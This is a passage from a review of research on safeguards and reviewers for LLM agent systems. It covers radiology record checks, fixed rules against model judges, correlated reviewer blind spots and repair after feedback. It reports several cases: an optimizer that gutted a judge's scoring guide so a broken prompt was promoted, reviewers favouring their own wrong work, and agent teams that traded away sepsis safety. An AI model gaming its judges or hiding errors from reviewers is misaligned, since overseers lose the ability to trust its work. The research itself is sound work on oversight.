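In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested fixed rules and a model checker in the same system. Six agents wrote records for invented patients, including notes on whether anyone had told the referring doctor about a finding. Most cases had a second version with a misleading document. Safeguards checked each action just before it changed the record.

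The 11 rules checked, for example, that a cited source existed, was current and belonged to the right patient and examination, and that any phone call the agent claimed appeared in the records. The model checker, Gemma 4 31B, then compared the agent's statements with all the documents the agent could open, looking for overstated certainty, wrong dates, contradictions and omissions.

| Safeguards | Runs with a serious error | Blocks that stopped a real violation |
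|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | – |
| With rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 (36%) |
| With rules and the model checker | 13.2% | 191 of 595 (32%) |

The reduction in errors from the rules could be due to chance (95% confidence interval: 6.1 points fewer errors to 0.5 more), but the further reduction from the checker probably wasn't (0.7 to 6.3 points fewer). About two-thirds of the blocks stopped acceptable actions. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from one rule that rejected any claim about a status with no defined check. Agents could revise blocked actions, so the safeguards didn't detectably reduce the share of tasks completed correctly.

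In one case, a scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lung, and nobody had documented telling the referring doctor. An agent listed a different finding, from the previous day's X-ray, as already communicated, but a rule blocked the entry because its source belonged to another examination. The rules couldn't catch an error in a letter from another hospital, which put a collapsed lung on the wrong side, because the letter was a real document about the right patient. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs whether or not they went on to make a serious error, so the problem was usually judgement.

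Gemma 4 was also one of the six agents, so in its runs the agent and the checker were the same model. Eminovic and colleagues repeated those runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker, and the rate of serious errors changed by −2.1 points (confidence interval −10.0 to +5.9). They made the same swap for a second agent, and the change across both agents was +2.1 points (−4.3 to +8.4).

So using a different and larger model had no clear benefit. But the first interval includes a reduction of 10 points, far more than the effect of adding the original checker, so the study can't rule out that the choice of model matters.

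### Fixed rules against model judges

A fixed rule gives the same result however persuasive the work sounds, but it applies only to what its author anticipated. Three studies compared the two kinds of check on the same cases. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) looked for planted faults in mathematical planning models. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) looked for memory errors in programs. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) graded whether agents had triggered a security flaw.

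| Study | Fixed check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* | Caught 47.7% of faults with no false alarms | Qwen caught 87.1%, with false alarms on 53.3% of correct models; five votes by DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 93.2%, with 11.7% |
| *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* | CPAchecker gave no wrong verdicts but left 247 cases undecided | Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4 errors and raised 354 false alarms |
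| *SEC-bench Pro* | Missed 56 of 106 successes and accepted 2 failures | Missed 7 of 106 successes and accepted 3 failures |

In the first two studies, the fixed checks were almost never wrong but left much undecided, while the models gave more answers but also more false alarms. In *SEC-bench Pro*, the rule was too narrow and rejected more than half of the correct results. Each of the two graders rejected the cases that the other wrongly accepted, so requiring both to agree would have removed all five false accepts.

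Combining mechanical checks and model judges in a fixed order can also help. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rules for grading maths answers were precise but often rejected correct ones, so it applied the rules first and used a model to check only the answers they rejected. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, prefers a stricter order for systems that rewrite their own prompts. In that order, a model judges questions no rule can settle, such as whether a change will work beyond the examples, but it can't approve anything a mechanical check has rejected.

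*PROBE* (2026) shows why a model judge may need such a limit. Its judge labelled 77% of a sample as policy violations, while people labelled 20%. As the researchers trained another model to provoke violations, the judge's reports of one kind of violation rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed check confirmed none of them.

Rules can fail just as badly. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote programs to check agents' work, and GPT-5.1's programs rejected 871 of 1,566 correct cases. In an early prototype Wahi describes, an optimizer replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving usable scores, so the surrounding software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. That default was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, and the system promoted the broken prompt as an improvement.

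Developers also can't rely on a model to decide which checks need judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that models overestimate what a verifier can check. It recommends deciding in advance which checks need judgement, though its main test had only 24 criteria that did.

### Whether evidence matters more than the model

The case for giving the reviewer different evidence from the creator is strongest in coding. Song's reviewers read the work without being told to run it, and no condition had an F1 score above 33%, whichever model reviewed. The contrast between Qiu and Gill's reviewer and Zhang and colleagues' critic suggests the same, but those two tests also used different models, tasks and instructions. No single study varied only the evidence.

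Other results suggest that the model does matter. In Jin and colleagues' study, models favoured their own errors even in a fresh context, and Dastidar's loop rescued fewer tasks when the creator interpreted the recalculated values. The radiology checker reduced errors even though it read only documents that the agent could also open. It may have helped because it only had to compare finished statements with their sources.

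So evidence probably matters more than the reviewer's model when running the work or looking up a record can settle the question. When the evidence still needs interpreting, as with the letter about the wrong lung, a better or different model might help more. Song proposes a larger experiment that varies the creator, the reviewer's model and the context independently. To test the claim about evidence, each reviewer would also have to judge the same work twice, once by reading it and once with the ability to run it.

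## How much a second and a third review add

A developer can put several reviewers in a row and release work only if all of them accept it. In Zhang and colleagues' coding tests, extra rounds soon added little. The value of another review depends mainly on whether it catches errors the earlier ones missed.

### Reviewers with unrelated mistakes

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) works out the simplest case using odds, the number of correct pieces of work for every wrong one. The invented reviewer from the section on measures received 80 correct pieces and 20 wrong ones, or odds of 4 to 1. It accepted 72 of the correct pieces and 4 of the wrong ones, so the odds among accepted work were 18 to 1. The review multiplied the odds by 4.5, the share of correct work it accepted (0.9) divided by the share of wrong work it accepted (0.2).

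If a second reviewer has the same rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, to 81 to 1. Together, k such reviewers multiply the original odds by 4.5ᵏ, so a few mediocre reviewers could make a system very reliable. A reviewer that accepts correct and wrong work equally often has a factor of 1, so repeating its review doesn't change the odds.

### Why the second reviewer faces harder errors

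Reviewers' mistakes are related if some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy and reviewers miss 10% of them, while the other half are hard and reviewers miss 50%, for an average of 30%. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer lets through 5 easy ones and 25 hard ones. The second lets through 13 of those 30, or 43%. It is as good as the first reviewer, but misses a larger share because most of the remaining errors are hard. If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, only 9 errors would survive both reviews.

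*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a formula for this. Let a be the chance that a review accepts a particular wrong answer. This chance varies between errors but is the same for every review of a given answer. An error therefore passes all k reviews with probability aᵏ, and the share of all errors that pass is the average of aᵏ across errors, written mₖ. In the example above, m₁ is 0.3 and m₂ is (0.1² + 0.5²) ÷ 2 = 0.13.

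Suppose for now that reviewers never reject correct work, and that a share p₀ of the answers is correct at the start. After k reviews, all of the correct answers remain, along with a share (1 − p₀) × mₖ that is wrong. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

rₖ = p₀ ÷ (p₀ + (1 − p₀) × mₖ).

If every error has the same chance of passing, mₖ is m₁ᵏ, and the formula gives Aksu's result. Any variation in that chance between errors makes mₖ larger than m₁ᵏ from the second review onwards.

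Han's main example starts with half the answers correct, an average false accept rate (m₁) of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same error. The correlation is (m₂ − m₁²) ÷ (m₁ × (1 − m₁)). It is 0 if all errors are equally hard to catch, and 1 if reviewers catch each error either always or never. Here m₂ is 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.153, so r₂ is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.153), or 86.7%.

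Longer chains require an assumption about how a varies. Han uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With these numbers, after j reviews, the next review accepts a share (0.7 + j) ÷ (2.33 + j) of the remaining errors. The table applies this formula to 1,000 answers, 500 of them wrong.

| Reviews | Errors left, unrelated mistakes | Errors left, correlation 0.3 | Share of remaining errors that the latest review accepted, correlation 0.3 | Accepted answers that are correct, unrelated mistakes | Accepted answers that are correct, correlation 0.3 |
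|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 77 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 14 | 48 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 86% | over 99.99% | 98.2% |

Five reviews still remove most of the errors that one review leaves. But a developer who measured how many errors one reviewer misses, and assumed that the reviewers' mistakes were independent, would expect 1 error to remain when 25 do.

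### The ceiling

In that example, enough reviews would catch any error. But mₖ can't fall below the share of errors that a reviewer always misses. If that share is 10%, 50 of the 500 wrong answers remain after any number of reviews, and reliability can't exceed 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90.9%.

A better creator raises this ceiling. If the creator were 90% correct, the ceiling would be 98.9% with the same blind spot. But the blind spot may grow as the creator improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o mini check school maths solutions by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model.

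The correlation is easier to measure than the ceiling. Han shows that two verdicts on each of a sample of the creator's own errors are enough to estimate the correlation. But five verdicts per error were not enough to clearly distinguish two simulated reviewers with different ceilings. One always accepted a tenth of the errors and had a ceiling of 90.9%, while the other accepted that same tenth 97% of the time and had a ceiling of 100%. Telling them apart took about 50 verdicts per error.

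Both measurements need a source of truth other than the reviewer, such as hidden tests. In one of Rajput and colleagues' experiments, the error rate as judged by the reviewer stayed near 3% while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%.

### When more reviews make the result worse

Real reviewers also reject correct work, and some correct answers, such as working code in an unusual style, are more likely to be rejected than others. Han's second example keeps the same errors, but each review accepts correct answers only 67% of the time on average.

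| Reviews | Correct answers left of 500 | Wrong answers left of 500 | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 231 | 77 | 75.1% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 28 | 9 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five reviews. The sixth accepts 76% of the remaining correct answers and 78% of the remaining errors, so it slightly lowers reliability. This happens because few correct answers are plainly right enough to pass almost every review, while errors that pass almost every review are more common. A reviewer that is useful on its first pass can still lower reliability on later ones.

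The peak depends on the numbers chosen, and most developers would stop earlier because five reviews reject 82% of the correct work. False rejects seem to reduce accuracy even when the creator can try again after a rejection, although Han suggests they only add time. Each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass, and Aksu's formula for a system that retries until something passes still includes the false reject rate.

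Han's model treats all reviews of an answer as interchangeable. That suits repeated runs of one reviewer, or reviewers with the same blind spots, better than a mixture of different checks. In the model, the creator also doesn't revise the work between reviews, although it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Han tested the method only on data simulated from the model. Those tests show that the method can recover known values, but not that real reviewers follow the formula.

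### What repeated reviews achieved in practice

Dong (2026) measured a real chain of this kind in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python programs, and GPT-5.6 Terra read each one up to eight times. A serious objection in any reading blocked the program. All the programs had passed the tests that Haiku could see, and hidden tests determined which were defective.

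One reading blocked 10.7% of the defective programs, and eight readings blocked 30.0%. Eight would have blocked about 60% if all the defects had been equally hard to spot. The eight readings also blocked 16.0% of the correct programs.

The practical benefit was small. Of the 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, 89.2% were correct. If Dong's rates held for all 1,020, releasing only those that survived eight readings would raise this to about 90.8%. Twelve more readings by two other models raised the share of defects blocked to 48.2%, but also raised the share of correct programs blocked to 36.0%. About 91.1% of the released programs would then be correct. The visible tests had already caught the easier defects, so the same reviewer might do much better on unfiltered code.

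The correlation of 0.3 in Han's example may also be too low for repeated runs of one model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), models repeatedly chose the better of two responses. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the correlation between repeated verdicts was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Five reviews would raise reliability in Han's first example from 76.9% to only 85% if the correlation were 0.7, and to 78% if it were 0.95.

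This is a rough guide, because Yang and colleagues studied majority votes on comparisons, not reviewers that must all accept. But their data support the general shape of Han's model. A beta distribution predicted the accuracy of the votes on LLMBar with a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for a calculation that assumed independence.

### Nine judges and about two votes

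Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose combined vote would be about as informative as the actual panel's. For n judges with an average correlation c between their errors, it is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c). Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so nine judges had an effective number of 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five judges gave 1.96, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the effective number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

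All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than those of individual judges, who were wrong 28% to 36% of the time, but the judges disagreed on two-thirds of the items. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the majority vote 77.7%, although a developer would need labelled examples to know which judge was best.

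Other groups of judges gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues' ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes, and a set of 16 was worth about 4.7. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges. Any number of similar judges would be worth at most 2.0 votes at the lower correlation and 1.4 at the higher. In the planted-error experiment from *When Does a Second Model Help?*, adding a third model to the best pair raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

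The effective number describes votes, so it can't give the maximum share of errors that a chain of reviewers can catch. That maximum depends on how often all the reviewers miss the same error, which an average correlation can understate. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. These models were solving problems, not reviewing solutions, but the same difficulty applies to estimating how often reviewers all miss the same error.

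### Where in a pipeline to spend checks

A system with several stages can also spread its checks across those stages. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong numbers in the output of the first of four agents that worked together to write financial reports. Simple programs then compared the numbers with reference figures, either after every handoff or only at the end.

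Without checks, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report, compared with 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with checks at every handoff. This comparison exaggerates the value of timing, because the final check could not send the report back for correction. The results for the individual handoff checks are more useful, with the first flagging 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. By the third handoff, a wrong figure was often part of a narrative and hard to match with its source.

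Together, the three checks flagged 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 points more than the first check alone, because the later checks mostly found the same errors again. If the checks had missed errors independently, they would have flagged 89.4%. Finding an error also didn't guarantee a good repair, since in 87 of 266 interventions the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one.

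Anand and Singh (November 2026) analyse the same choice mathematically in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*. In their model, each stage introduces a new error with probability g, and a check removes an error inherited from the previous stage with probability d. In a long chain, the share of faulty work settles at g ÷ (g + d − g × d). If g is 5%, this share is 13% when checks catch 35% of inherited errors, 7% when they catch 70%, and 5% when they catch all of them. Even a perfect check of a stage's inputs can't remove the errors that the stage itself introduces, so the last stage's output also needs a check.

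Under the model, a stronger check is worth using if its extra cost is no more than the cost of an error × (1 − g) × the share of inputs that are faulty × the increase in the catch rate. Suppose an error costs $100, g is 5% and a stronger check raises the catch rate from 50% to 80%. The stronger check is then worth up to $5.70 more per item if 20% of the inputs are faulty, and up to $0.57 more if 2% are faulty.

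Together, the two papers favour putting the strongest check at an early handoff that receives many errors, while the original figures are still easy to compare. Anand and Singh also consider a check that uses few resources, such as running tests, but whose tools may silently stop working properly. As evidence of a problem grows, the best choice can shift from this check to an independent reviewer, or to no check if the errors a reviewer would prevent don't justify the resources it would use. They tested the allocation rules only in simulations and assumed in their model that agents' errors are independent.

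Checks also use resources that could go to the work itself. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that under a fixed token budget, a worthwhile check must prevent more failures than the agent would have avoided with the tokens it uses. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), a fixed overhead per check can make it better to wait several steps between checks, but if the resources used are simply proportional to the amount of work checked, the best interval is one step.

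### Failure categories that every similar reviewer misses

An average catch rate can hide a type of failure that a reviewer never catches. Developers could look for such failures by sorting known errors into the categories of a failure taxonomy and recording how often the reviewer accepts errors in each category. If the reviewer catches half the errors in a category, and different ones on different runs, a second run may be worth paying for. If it catches almost none, developers need a different kind of check.

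In another of Dong's experiments, a program checked whether the numbers in scientific reports matched the results files and logs. It flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in the report, the results files and the logs. Running the program again would have given the same results. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code. The model also objected to 12 of the 74 reports meant to be correct, although 8 of those objections were about real flaws in how Dong had prepared the reports.

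A reviewer that uses a different type of model can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares LLM judges with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

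Reviewers who see only the specification and the work may be unable to catch some errors. After 40 readings across six reviewer set-ups, no reviewer had flagged 32 of Dong's 110 defective programs. Two models, one of which had run the study, judged that in 25 of these the specification didn't settle what the hidden tests required. Likewise, ten reviewers could all accept the invented sales report if they saw only the planner's brief.

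## Can a reviewer catch an error in the task description?

In the invented sales example, the report overstated March sales by $4,000. The error could have happened in three ways, and a reviewer would need different information to catch it in each case.

| What went wrong | In the sales example | What the reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Unclear request** | The owner asks for monthly sales totals and doesn't mention refunds. | The owner's answer to a question, or a substitute such as last year's report |
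| **Garbled brief** | The owner asks for totals excluding refunds, and the planner drops the condition. | The owner's request beside the planner's brief |
| **Ignored brief** | The planner passes on the condition, and the coder adds up all sales anyway. | The brief beside the code and the totals |

If the request is unclear, a reviewer who opens the orders file can notice the refunds column and ask about it. Rejecting the work instead would only replace the coder's guess with the reviewer's.

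A brief can also become garbled when an orchestrator splits the task. *Dittany* (2026) describes agents that each complete their assigned work while the combined result leaves part of the user's request unresolved. Each brief may look fine by itself, so the reviewer has to compare the full set with the request. The reviewer also can't rely on finding a condition from the request somewhere in the messages. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* notes that a fact can appear in a conversation and never reach either agent's records.

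The finished work often doesn't show which of the three happened. The fixed word list in ChatDev's Wordle game, for example, could mean that the coder ignored the user's instruction or never received it.

### Building on unnoticed mistakes

An ignored requirement should be the easiest error to catch, because the requirement is written in the task description. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested how often coding agents notice that they have missed a requirement. The "broken assumption" is that earlier work is correct.

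The study took 280 stretches of development history from 140 open-source Python projects and turned each into a chain of 20 requests. Models wrote the specifications from tests the original developers had added, and the agents never saw those tests. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, received the requests one at a time. Each request started a fresh conversation, but the agent worked on the code left from the previous request. Nobody told the agents whether they had succeeded.

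On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains, where completing a chain means that the final code passed every test. The length of the chains helps explain this gap. If each of the 20 requests in a chain had an independent 95% chance of success, only 36% of chains would have no failures, and 39% actually had none.

A controlled comparison gives better evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes. After an unnoticed mistake, three models failed the next request 22% to 29% of the time, compared with 6% to 14% when they attempted the same requests on the developers' correct code. For one of them, Claude Fable 5, the difference could be chance. Every model did almost as well on agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests as on human code, with a gap of less than four percentage points.

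The agents rarely noticed their mistakes. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run were wrong 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Cuadron and Gupta explain that agents "test what they wrote, not what was asked". Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

A model sorted the 4,787 failed requests by cause. In 14%, the agent left out part of the specification, the clearest case of ignoring the brief. In 28%, it broke something that had worked before. A second model re-examined the doubtful cases and classified the hidden tests as stricter than the specification, or in conflict with it, in 17% of all failures. In those cases, the brief itself may have been unclear. These shares are rough because two models assigned the same label only 55% of the time in an earlier check.

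A brief can mislead by leaving out earlier requirements, as happened in one chain of requests for cleo, a library for command-line programs. One request was to add three decorators (markers that add behaviour to a function), each of which had to register a command when used alone. The next was to add a way to combine them, and its brief didn't mention using one alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in a fresh conversation, saw that the decorators were new and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. Its code passed the new request's own test but broke two of the previous request's tests.

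A reviewer who had only the latest request could reasonably have accepted this. Five of the ten models got it right on their first attempt, so the existing code apparently held enough clues for a careful agent. But the same problem appeared in 38.5% of the first failures in a chain, where the code passed every test for the new request and broke only earlier behaviour.

### Why reviewers barely beat chance

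Cuadron and Gupta then had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they weren't told which model had written the code. On average, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Pairs in which it rejected only the wrong one |
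|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |

The wrong implementations were hard cases because their authors had already tested and submitted them, but GPT-6 Astra's results are still odd. It rejected about 60% of the wrong work and 58% of the correct work. If its two verdicts on a pair had been unrelated, it would have rejected only the wrong one in about a quarter of pairs. It did so in 8.6%, and usually gave both implementations the same verdict. Its verdicts probably depended more on something the two shared, such as how it interpreted the request, than on the difference between them.

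The reviewers' tests support the same conclusion. The tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but in only 2% to 13% of pairs did they fail the wrong implementation and pass the correct one. In a related experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and 44% to 70% of those test suites failed the developers' correct code. Running the code helps only if the reviewer knows what the result should be, and these reviewers often didn't know.

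The three GPT reviewers also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'.

Even the best reviewer here, Claude Opus 5.5, would be awkward to use because most of its rejections would be wrong. About 86 in 1,000 requests failed in the chains. At the rates in the table, it would reject about 20 of those 86, along with 71 correct ones. Its false reject rate might be lower on ordinary work, because the test used only requests that some model had got wrong.

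### What the agents could repair

Agents did much better with outside information. In one set of experiments, an agent that had failed a request received a message that verification had failed, with no details. In another, the message also listed the failing tests.

| Model and setting | Repaired after one bare message | Repaired after one message naming the tests | Repaired after repeated bare messages |
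|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same conversation | 30.0% | 46.4% | 53.9% (8 rounds) |
| Kimi K3, same conversation | 29.5% | 46.8% | 58.7% (8 rounds) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fresh conversation | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% (4 rounds) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, fresh conversation | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% (4 rounds) |

Naming the tests once helped about as much as three bare rejections in the same conversation, and more than four bare rejections in a fresh one. A test's name can reveal which requirement the agent missed, so the message partly corrects the task description. Naming the tests also led agents to change more. In the fresh conversations, 12% to 13% of repairs with named tests broke something that had worked, compared with 5% to 7% of other repairs.

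Sending the bare message after failed requests throughout a chain raised average completion from 51% to 59%. Once a mistake was repaired, it no longer made the next request more likely to fail. But the messages came from the hidden tests, and a real reviewer would have to detect the errors itself.

### Reviewing the brief before work starts

A system can also check the brief before the creator begins, for example by writing a task contract that includes acceptance criteria. For the sales report, one criterion might be that an order refunded in full adds nothing to the monthly total. Writing this down forces somebody to decide how to treat refunds. But a planner that has already omitted the refund condition will probably omit it from the criteria too, so the criteria should come from the owner's request, or the owner should approve them.

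Cuadron and Gupta ran a large review of this kind while building their benchmark. Three models checked 6,688 specifications against the hidden tests for behaviour that the tests required but the text didn't mention. All three accepted 75% of the specifications immediately. They reported 8,539 findings in the other 1,699, and models rewrote most of these specifications until all three reviewers agreed, though 62 remained in dispute.

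So models can find many gaps in a task description when they have something reliable to compare it with, but in ordinary work nobody has the hidden tests. If the 17% figure above is roughly right, some unclear specifications got through even this review, although another model or attempt had completed nearly all of the requests in question.

If the user hasn't stated a requirement anywhere, the only remedy is to ask. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a GPT agent with an incomplete banking task asked which company's transactions to look for, where to save the results and what format to use. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such questions help, using 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The coding agent got an incomplete request and, until it began coding, could question a simulated client that knew the full requirements.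 A supervisor agent checked each reply before the coding agent saw it.

| Information before coding | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, with questions | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking the simulated client questions closed 62% of the gap for one model and 52% for the other. Part of the gain probably came from mundane details, such as how to start the program, which the acceptance tests depend on. Real clients may also give worse answers than the simulated one, which had the full requirements. In the original Upwork conversations, clients revealed 69% of their later requirements in the first quarter of the exchange, so even a good review at the start would have come too early to catch almost a third of them.

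Li and colleagues also tested whether agents had understood the answers to their questions. A separate copy of the agent explained specific requirements, with no further questions allowed. The code met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the explanation was right, and 34% to 68% of the time when it was wrong, depending on the model. A reviewer could therefore catch some misunderstandings by asking the creator to explain the brief before starting work. This wouldn't catch every error, since 6% to 8% of requirements had a correct explanation but faulty code.

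### Sending each fault back to its source

When a check finds a fault, the system has to decide whether to redo the work or change the brief. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system that bases this decision on the type of fault. The system turns a task description into a plan for several agents, looks up outside information and writes each agent's code. A verifier then checks each agent, with up to three passes.

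| Fault | Response |
|---|---|
| The code doesn't follow the agent's specification. | Write new code, using the verifier's feedback. |
| Outside information is missing or wrong. | Do the research again. |
| The planned inputs and outputs don't work. | Make a new plan. |

When an agent fails during a run, the system retries it, reruns an earlier agent whose output caused the failure, or replans that part of the work. Suppose a function should return true only if two numbers differ by less than a threshold, but the coder's version also returns true when they differ by exactly the threshold. If the agent that analysed the request left out this distinction, the coder received a faulty description, and the system reruns the earlier agent. If the analysis included the distinction, the coder ignored it and has to try again.

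With GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, Meta-Agent averaged 82.7 on six benchmarks, compared with 80.3 for AFlow, an earlier system that designs agent workflows automatically. Almost all of the difference came from MATH, where Meta-Agent scored 69.6 and AFlow scored 56.2. Their averages on the other five benchmarks differed by less than 0.2 points. Removing verification lowered Meta-Agent's score on DROP, a reading test, from 82.7 to 75.6, a larger drop than removing any other single component caused.

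This supports having a verifier but gives little evidence about the routing. Xu and Tai ran each configuration once, didn't compare their routing with simply retrying, and don't report how often the verifier identified the right type of fault.

None of the three responses involves asking the user. In the coding example, the first agent settles ambiguities by itself and records its decisions. If a request for sales totals is unclear, the agent might decide to ignore refunds, and every later agent would follow that decision.

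Their maths example has a different weakness because the verifier's listed inputs include the first agent's restatement of the problem but not the original. If the first agent miscopied a number, the verifier could approve a correct solution to the wrong problem.

### What the reviewer should read

Giving the reviewer the user's original words could help it catch an error in the task description, but a statement of what the work is meant to do can also bias the review. In the Selenium task described earlier, reviewers took a comment about a condition's purpose as evidence that the condition worked. Withholding the request makes the reviewer judge what the work actually does.

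The planted-error experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* somewhat supports this view, because reviewers did about as well without the original request as with it. But a reader can find many of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, without knowing what the user asked for.

| What the reviewer reads besides the work | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Missing features, and sound work that answers a different question |
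| The planner's brief | Conditions that the planner dropped or changed |
| The user's latest request | Requirements from earlier requests, and ambiguities that it resolves the same way as the creator |
| All the user's requests and answers | Needs that the user never stated |

Withholding the request can also cause false rejects, because a reviewer that isn't given the limits of the task may require extra behaviour. This happened with the astropy patch, which failed after the coder tried to meet that requirement.

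A system can give the reviewer the user's request without the creator's reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues did with the critic in one of their designs. This removes one source of bias and keeps the information needed to catch a garbled brief. A more cautious system could have the reviewer record what the work does before reading the request. For the sales report, the reviewer would first note that the totals include refunded orders, then see from the owner's request that this was a mistake.

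## What happens after a reviewer reports a problem

A review stage can fail even when the reviewer correctly identifies an error, because the agents may not fix it. The terminal agents described earlier repaired only about half of the errors that their first check exposed, and in Wang and colleagues' failed runs no response removed an error completely.

An agent can notice a mistake without recovering from it, and it can recover even when its own reasoning missed the mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents' own reasoning overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, but the agents still solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages showed them what was wrong. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. They rarely got feedback that clear, so they couldn't reach a confirmed fix. The tasks also differed in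 other ways, and the researchers call this contrast directional.

### Teams that leave a known problem alone

In a team, an agent may see a problem and treat it as someone else's responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five Claude models from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview. In the basic team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder.

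One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It can't do both, because treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score, which is the share of cases caught, shows how the agents settled the conflict. The other programming job was to write a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones.

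With Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 points lower than single agents on the sepsis task. They scored about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 points lower with the other two models. On the recommender task, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview (3 points) and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the others. So a stronger model didn't reliably make a safer team, and the gap on one task didn't predict the gap on the other.

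The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the estimated gain in safety score over the basic team, in points, across all five models.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
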